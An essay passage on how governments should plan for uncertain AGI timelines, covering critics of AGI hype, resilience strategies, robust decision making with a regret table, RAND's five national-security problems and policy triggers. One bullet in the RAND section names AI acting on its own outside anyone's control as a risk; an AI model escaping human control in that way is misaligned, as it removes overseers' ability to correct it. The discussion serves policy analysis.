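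In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) gives an early example of policy focused too far in the future. Voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated that year applied only to models more powerful than any that existed, so companies largely avoided accountability for the products they were already selling. He was also sceptical about the technology, noting that huge investments in self-driving cars had yet to pay off. That evidence is out of date, but his objection to the commitments didn't depend on it.

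### Does planning for AGI do harm?

Some critics think talk of AGI already makes policy worse. Hanna and Bender call such talk a cover for abandoning the social contract. They cite Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who argued that people shouldn't worry about emissions from AI data centres because AGI will solve climate change. They also say promises of AGI helped motivate Stargate, a huge data-centre project announced at the White House, and a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the House of Representatives passed in 2025.

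The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It says the idea keeps attracting investment and gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI people already use. It also says programmers become the experts on everything, while nurses, for example, have to fight for a say in how hospitals use AI. It thinks warnings about catastrophe have much the same effect as promises about AGI, because they make AI seem all-powerful and encourage an arms race.

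Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, adds that officials often don't know what they are planning for. He describes a conversation in which Ben Buchanan, a former AI adviser to President Biden, and the journalist Ezra Klein considered several definitions of AGI and settled on systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio remarks that this definition could describe a pocket calculator.

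Most of these examples are about governments that help companies build AGI or remove rules to speed it up. A government that prepares for AGI to go wrong often does the opposite, because it needs rules and inspectors. The critics also offer examples rather than measurements, so it is hard to tell how much the idea of AGI has changed policy. Congress, for instance, might have tried to stop state regulation even without the idea of AGI, because the industry wanted it to.

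The critics' technical arguments have held up less well than their political ones. The AI Now Institute repeated the claim that AI cannot create anything and can only remix what people have made, which is hard to defend after the mathematical proofs of 2026. But Schmidt's advice to rely on AGI in climate policy is bad even if AGI is likely. Such a policy is as fragile as a pension policy that rules AGI out, because if AGI came late or couldn't help, the carbon dioxide would already be in the air.

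Much of what the critics want would be worthwhile with or without AGI. Nurses should have a say in how hospitals use AI, because they know where it is likely to fail. Tests that reflect real jobs would help buyers of today's products and give better warning of more capable ones. Salvaggio also sensibly suggests that governments start from a specific goal and ask which abilities it requires. But avoiding planning for AGI altogether would be a mistake, because a contingency plan costs little and doesn't require anyone to believe the companies' forecasts.

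### Institutions and resilience first

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, offer a way to take powerful AI seriously without treating its effects as automatic. They announced a new research organisation in November 2026 and set out four beliefs behind it:

- Advanced AI could transform society and bring broad benefits.
- The speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it does so, more than the speed of technical progress.
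- Institutions keep society stable during the change, but they need serious reform.
- Protecting society will take many kinds of defence, and resilience is the one that people neglect most.

Kapoor and colleagues illustrate their approach with medicine. An enthusiast may say that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and a sceptic may answer that clinical trials will still take years. The researchers agree with the sceptic, but think the next step is to find out how to make drug testing faster. That would be worth doing even if AI never discovered another drug.

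The weakness of this view is that criminals and enemy states don't have to wait for institutions to change. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay from the same newsletter, accepts this but argues that restricting access to AI is still a poor solution, because AI has no equivalent of the enriched uranium that makes nuclear weapons hard to build. It says the most advanced models are at most a few months ahead of widely available ones, so governments should use that time to strengthen defences. A few months can be valuable, though, and the essay itself supports letting evaluators test models before release to give defenders more time to prepare.

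Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) recommends making resilience the central goal of AI policy, and defines it as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that operators of US critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. Their concern is about the AI that companies are installing now, so it applies whether or not anyone builds AGI.

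The word "resilience" has become so popular that it has lost some of its meaning. ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* consulted more than 50 experts, who couldn't fully agree on a definition. Some meant restoring files after an AI agent deletes them, while others meant not depending on a single model. A government that funds "resilience" without saying what has to survive could end up paying for almost anything. It would do better to set a test, such as switching off a power company's AI system and timing how long staff take to run the network without it.

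### Plans that work in many futures

Sarma and colleagues separate measures that are useful on any timeline from those that make sense only on some. The first group includes technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track progress and forums for international coordination. A government needs these whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or by a completely new method. The second group includes strict near-term safety requirements, which assume that AGI will come soon, and waiting to see what happens to jobs, which assumes that it won't.

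They also recommend different timing for different policies:

- **Security** measures should respond when someone shows that a dangerous ability exists, without waiting for a product, and should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines.
- **Support for research and innovation** should continue steadily, because stopping and restarting it is expensive.
- **Help for workers** can follow observed changes in jobs and wages, but governments must build the systems that deliver it in advance.

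The last recommendation matters a good deal for pensions and education. A government can wait for job losses before it pays extra unemployment benefit, but it needs years to legislate for and set up the benefit, retraining places and insurance that workers can take from job to job. Sarma and colleagues add that retraining may not be enough if AI automates many kinds of office work at once, because comparable new jobs may not appear.

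It is less clear that the advice about innovation is right on every timeline. It covers research and infrastructure for AI itself, and someone who thinks AGI is near and dangerous could reasonably want less of that.

Researchers at RAND, including Robert Lempert, developed a method called *robust decision making* for problems like this. Analysts start with a plan, whereas planners usually agree on the most likely future first and then look for the best plan for it. The analysts use a computer to try their plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, find out what the futures where it fails have in common, change the plan to deal with them, and try again. Water agencies in the American West have used the method to plan for droughts that nobody can forecast.

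One way to compare plans is by their *regret*, which is how much more a plan costs in a given future than the best plan for that future:

regret = cost of the plan − cost of the best available plan

Here is an invented example with three plans and three futures. Each cell gives the total cost, including any damage, with the regret in brackets.

| Plan | AI stays below human level | Human-level AI in 15 years | Human-level AI in 3 years |
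|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the possibility | 0 (0) | 60 (35) | 100 (50) |
| Build expertise and set triggers | 5 (5) | 25 (0) | 65 (15) |
| Start a crash programme | 30 (30) | 30 (5) | 50 (0) |

The middle plan is best in only one of the three futures, but its regret never exceeds 15, while the other two plans can have regrets of 50 and 30. It is therefore the most robust of the three, and the planner can determine this without assigning any probabilities.

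The choice still depends on probabilities. Compared with ignoring the possibility, the middle plan costs 5 more if AI stays below human level and saves 35 in either of the other futures, so it is cheaper on average if the chance of human-level AI is above 5/40, or 12.5 percent. A planner who can't settle on an exact forecast may find it much easier to judge whether the chance is above 12.5 percent. The method can still mislead if the futures are badly chosen. If someone adds a future with an absurdly large disaster, that future will determine the result, just as a huge L does in the threshold rule.

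### RAND's five hard problems

Mitre and his colleague Joel Predd used a similar approach in the paper behind Mitre's testimony to the Senate. According to RAND, they did not try to guess whether AGI would come in a few years, in a few decades or never. They identified five problems that it would create for national security:

- It might give one country a sudden "wonder weapon", such as the ability to break through an enemy's cyber defences in a single strike.
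- It might shift the balance of military power more gradually, as armed forces adopt it.
- It might teach people without expert knowledge to make dangerous weapons.
- It might act on its own, outside anyone's control.
- The race to build it might cause instability or war, even if nobody succeeds.

Mitre's main advice is to avoid solving one problem in a way that makes another worse. A national project to build AGI quickly might secure America's lead, but it could push China to race harder. A moratorium would lower the risk of losing control of an AI, but another country might use the time to get ahead. In his testimony he recommended that officials learn what current AI can do, let military specialists experiment with it, and write plans for events such as a loss of control.

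This advice doesn't depend much on AGI either. Mythos showed that a model can threaten computer networks without being an AGI. The race could cause the fifth even if AGI turned out to be impossible, because governments act on what they expect.

David Frelinger and Karl Mueller focus on that last danger in a RAND podcast (2026) about their "AGI Rideout" strategy, which takes its name from nuclear planning. In the 1950s, each superpower feared that a surprise attack would destroy its weapons, so its leaders might have felt they had to strike at once in a crisis. By the late 1960s, enough weapons could survive an attack that leaders had time to think. Frelinger and Mueller want countries to be able to absorb shocks from AI in the same way, so that a rival's breakthrough doesn't force them into a hasty decision. They say most of their argument applies to any very advanced AI, however people define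 AGI.

### Have RAND's triggers been met?

A trigger is an observable event, named in advance, that obliges a planner to revisit a policy. For example, Sarma and colleagues say planners would have to revise the assumptions behind longer timelines if AI systems showed they could complete multiweek software projects autonomously, or if AI substantially automated more than 50 percent of AI research.

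AI has met the first trigger for at least some projects, such as the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which would have taken people far longer than a few weeks to write. But nobody has shown that AI can do as well without a known proof to follow and software that catches every mistake. In ordinary software projects, customers change their minds, and a program can pass every test and still not do what they need. The trigger's wording also leaves unclear whether one success is enough and how much human help is allowed.

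The second trigger doesn't appear to have been met. In October 2026 OpenAI's agents still failed at most research tasks of a few hours, and most code changes at Google DeepMind still needed human help. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers that leading AI agents wrote when asked to do open-ended AI research. They plan to repeat the test with better models. Whether the trigger has been met also depends on what counts as research, because AI could write more than half of a company's code long before it ran half of the company's projects without help.

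Sarma and colleagues recommend using their indicators to guide regular assessment, without promising a particular response in advance. They point out that AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests designed to last for years, and that no single achievement changed policy dramatically. People argue about whether a threshold matters once AI has crossed it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can foresee.

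A trigger can still force a review without dictating the result. For that to work, someone outside the AI companies has to measure it, and the rule has to say who must respond and by when. The reviews also have to be frequent, because new models can appear soon after an assessment. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues described AI models as having limited ability to carry out complex national security operations on their own. Anthropic announced Mythos that April.

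Systems that change slowly, such as pensions, can use slower triggers. Social Security's trustees expect labour's share of GDP to rise from 58.0 percent to 61.2 percent by 2035. Congress could require them to publish a plan for other revenue within six months if the share instead stayed below 56 percent for a full year. Even if AI didn't cause the fall, the pension system would need the money.
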